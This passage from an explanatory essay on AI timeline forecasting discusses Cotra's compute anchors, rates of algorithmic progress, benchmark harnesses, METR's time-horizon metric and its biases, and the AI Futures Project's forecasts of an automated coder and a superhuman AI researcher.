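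She had warned in her report that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was the AlexNet study, and later research found that the measured rate of progress can vary tenfold depending on the task. AlexNet's performance was impressive in 2012, but researchers soon found it easy to match, and there was little left to gain. Methods for the most capable models had much more room to improve.

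The comparison comes from John Crox, who in 2025 checked the inputs that Cotra and Davidson had used. Physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year and algorithms improve threefold, so effective compute grows about 10.7-fold a year. Astral Codex Ten says the two forecasters had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold. This may be a mistake, since the same number appears as the actual growth in physical compute. The trends Cotra assumed for the years after 2025 imply that effective compute would grow only about 2.4-fold a year.

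The choice of anchor also matters less when effective compute grows faster. At 2.4-fold a year, effective compute takes nine years to get from Cotra's short-horizon median to her medium-horizon median, but at 10.7-fold a year it takes less than three and a half. A forecaster who was badly wrong about the anchor but right about growth could therefore still have produced a useful date.

When Crox put new numbers into Davidson's model, the predicted date for full automation of the economy moved from the early 2040s to about 2030. Faster growth alone would have moved it to late 2034. Crox also judged that the models of late 2024 could automate about 2.5 per cent of the tasks in AI research, which in Davidson's model lowers the compute needed for full automation from 1e36 FLOP to 2e32. The new requirement therefore depends on an estimate of what existing AI can do, and a share as small as 2.5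 per cent is very hard to measure.

Astral Codex Ten also concludes that events have ruled out Cotra's short-horizon anchor, which assumes horizons of seconds, because models already do most tasks that take people seconds and still aren't human-level. This confuses the length of the tasks a finished system can do with Cotra's horizon, which is the amount of experience a system needs before it gets useful feedback in training. Cotra's horizon doesn't directly determine the longest task the finished system can do. On the 3x estimate, Grok 4's training also used almost two orders of magnitude less compute than the short-horizon anchor requires.

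Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had pointed out a more general fault in the forecast. Cotra used probability distributions for the compute required but single values for trends such as the price of compute. If she had also treated the rate of algorithmic progress as uncertain, she would have given more probability to early dates.

### How fast the requirement falls

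The estimates of algorithmic progress differ partly because researchers hold different things constant. The table shows how long it would take at each rate to cut a compute requirement by a factor of 1,000, which is the gap between the brain figure and the easy boundary.

| What the estimate holds constant | Yearly gain in efficiency | Years to gain a factor of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumption for transformative AI | About 1.3x | 26 |
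| How well a language model predicts text | About 3x | 6.3 |
| Scores across many benchmarks | About 6x, with wide uncertainty | 3.9 |
| A level of ability that an earlier model has already reached | 16x to 60x | 2.5 to 1.7 |

The rates in the last row are for developers catching up with a leader. These developers know the goal is possible, and they can train on text the leader's model has written. The leader may also have used far more compute than necessary because it was trying to get there first. The rates are a good guide to how quickly the compute needed for an existing ability falls, but we can't use them to predict when a new ability will appear.

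The NanoGPT speedrun is a rare case where the hardware stayed the same. Volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. Between May 2024 and 2026 they cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Their 82 improvements together made training 33 times as fast, or nearly six times as fast each year. Some of them made better use of the chip without changing the number of operations, so the gain in algorithmic efficiency was smaller. The task was also the kind of narrow, well-defined target that Cotra thought would improve unusually fast.

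These rates are all for training, but the easy, medium and hard classes are based on the processing needed to run a program. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running AI at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level. At those rates, a 1,000-fold fall takes between one year and a little over three. Costs also fall when chips get cheaper or companies accept lower profits, so the number of operations must be falling more slowly than the cost. Even if it fell at half the slowest rate, measured in orders of magnitude, a program in the middle of the medium class would be matched by one in the easy class in a little over six years.

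### One model with two scores

Better software around a network can also change what the network achieves. ARC-AGI-3 is a test made of small, unfamiliar video games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the games, but the best AI model scored about 0.5 per cent when the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026.

On 3 September the foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra: 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 per cent with another. A harness is the software that describes the game to the model, passes on its moves and controls what it can still see of earlier turns. The second harness used features that OpenAI had designed to control what the model can still see. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, cites the higher score as evidence that the model has saturated the test, meaning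 that it has almost no room left to improve.

Both scores come from the same network after the same training, so a shortage of training compute can't explain why Astra failed some games with the standard harness. Astra could do nearly all of those games once it had a better way to keep track of what had happened. The compute used to run it may also have changed. A model that remembers more can take more turns before it gets lost, which uses more processing, but it also spends less processing on rediscovering the rules.

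The processing requirement therefore depends on both the network and its harness. Someone who had seen only the 62.7 per cent score might have concluded that the remaining games needed a larger model. The foundation treats the standard harness as the fair way to compare companies, and 62.7 per cent is the better number for that purpose. The higher score is more useful for finding out what the network can do with a given amount of compute.

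### Solved problems and rejected research

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent. Fourteen months later, OpenAI reported that Astra had solved 98 per cent of a corrected version, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

AI systems have done worse at research that is harder to check. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, the questions behind two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. The study covered only these two cases, and newer models have come out since.

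However, the newer models have fallen short on similar work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 test of six models on tasks that Epoch's staff do. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the highest scorers on Epoch's general capability index. In the same month METR, which measures what AI models can do, asked models to design new tests of AI. Its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

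That article attributes the pattern to how developers train their models. In reinforcement learning, a system tries many solutions and adjusts itself towards the ones that succeed. This works well for mathematics and code because a computer can check each attempt immediately. It is much harder to use for choosing a research direction, where success may take months to recognise and people may still disagree about it. Cotra tried to capture this problem with her horizon length.

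Research judgment might not need more processing to run, because a model could already be large enough and lack only the right training. Research judgment could then be hard to train and still belong in the easy or medium class. The rejected papers don't show whether this is the case.

METR has also tried to measure research ability in money. It compares the cost of getting the same improvement from an AI and from a person, counting labour, running the AI and compute for experiments. AI is usually cheaper for small improvements and people for large ones. METR defines the "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which the two cost the same.

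METR chose the NanoGPT speedrun for its first measurements. Two of the most active volunteers helped it estimate that each 1 per cent gain in speed took about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. Most of that time went on ideas that failed. Six models then tried to improve a record from March 2026, with up to $10,000 to spend on each attempt. The Decoder reports that their horizons ranged from zero to about $3,300. GPT-5 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 made training about 1 per cent faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5 per cent.

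The models started from a program that people had already improved 78 times, so the easy gains had already been made. The human cost is also very uncertain, and an error in estimating it would change every horizon. But a measure in dollars can record partial success, which a pass-or-fail test can't.

### Difficulty measured in hours

METR's time horizon, the most widely used alternative to compute, rates a task's difficulty by how long the task takes a person.

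1. Skilled people do a large set of software tasks, and METR records how long each one takes them.
2. An AI model attempts the same tasks.
3. METR fits a curve to the results, with success becoming less likely as the logarithm of the human time increases. The model's time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. METR also publishes horizons for 80 per cent, which are shorter.

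*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy Lee, 2026) lists some of the results. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes in 2023. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, reached 40 minutes in late 2024, GPT-5 reached 3 hours in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026.

The last of these is very imprecise. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks and too few were left to show where it starts to fail. By May METR considered any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update for METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, with much longer and more open-ended tasks. They note in its full title that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure".

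Hours are an odd unit for ability. The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 was twice the one for GPT-5.2, which had come out two months earlier. If ability were proportional to hours, AI would have progressed as much in those two months as in its whole earlier history. METR avoids this by using a logarithmic scale, on which every doubling is an equal step, but those steps may not be equally difficult either.

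Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Most of the improvement between GPT-4 and o1 was in the 2-to-30-minute range. The later improvement from 40 minutes to 12 hours was outside it, so that improvement is more impressive than it appears from the earlier numbers.

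Timing people is also expensive, and experts increasingly refuse to do long programming tasks without AI help. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) estimates difficulty from which models solve which tasks, then uses that estimate to predict how long a person would take. This makes it cheap to add new benchmarks. But if every model fails a task, we can't tell from these results whether it is slightly too difficult for them or a thousand times too difficult.

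How long a task takes a person leaves out other things that make it difficult. Two tasks may each take a programmer two hours, but one has clear instructions and an automatic check, while the other begins with finding out what the customer wants. Test designers tend to choose tasks of the first kind because they are easier to mark, so the results make AI look better at ordinary work than it is. In 2026, some evaluators proposed recording several features of each task, including how long a person takes with AI help, what someone would pay for the result and how much information people have to give the AI along the way. They particularly favoured the combined cost of human and AI labour, since measuring it lets people work with AI as they normally would. But this cost falls as AI gets cheaper, so a task rated in 2026 would need a new rating in 2027.

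Companies' records of their own work suggest that the bias is large. Ramez Naam's essay *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) uses OpenAI and Google data on how often AI succeeds at tasks inside the companies. At Google, models succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes. For OpenAI, the figure is about 16 minutes after Naam adjusted for impossible or ambiguous requests. The time horizons that forecasters infer from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

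Part of the gap arises because METR's times are for generally skilled programmers, and a specialist who knows the project can be up to ten times as fast. Even if the full factor of ten applies, AI is still three or four times worse at the companies' tasks than the benchmarks imply. Naam also finds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend. However, the companies' staff choose the AI's tasks and may try harder ones as the models improve, which would hide some of the progress.

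### Forecasts that start from AI's own progress

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, works largely in the opposite direction from Cotra. It extends a trend in what AI can do to a chosen level and uses the result to set the effective compute required.

Its main milestone is the automated coder, an AI so good that an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He now thought an automated coder would need an 80 per cent time horizon of one year, down from three. With horizons doubling every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

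Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had an 80 per cent horizon of about 4 hours in early 2026. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 500 times as long, which is about nine doublings. If each doubling takes four months, the horizon will reach a working year in early 2029. Kokotajlo's date is earlier, and forecasters disagree about whether the doublings will speed up as horizons get longer.

In August the group called this disagreement a huge weakness of the method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) add in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They introduced two other ways to set the requirement and prefer the one that uses coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies.

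An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the group subtracts 1 and tracks how quickly the remainder doubles. If AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast, the remainder is 0.5, and successive doublings take the uplift to 2, 3, 5 and 9. The forecaster has to decide what uplift an automated coder would provide and count the doublings needed to reach it. Uplift is closer to the milestone than a benchmark is, since it concerns real engineers at the companies in question. But engineers are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them, and companies publish few measurements.

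The other candidate is revenue. It is easy to measure, and customers have a reason not to pay for AI that doesn't work. But it also depends on prices and on how quickly businesses change their habits, and spending can grow faster than ability plausibly could. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was doubling roughly every month, which would be about 4,000-fold growth in a year.

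These forecasts can change quickly. In early November METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with 1.3 to 3 times plausible. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from this that AI was speeding up progress about 1.7 times. All the forecasters in the group now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They meant an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Before this update, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given only a 50 per cent chance of it before 2029.

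Outsiders can't fully check the estimate behind this change, because Anthropic made METR remove the most important evidence from its report. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration. If they are right, part of the apparent acceleration would end when spending grew more slowly. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thought the group had moved in the right direction but too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent.
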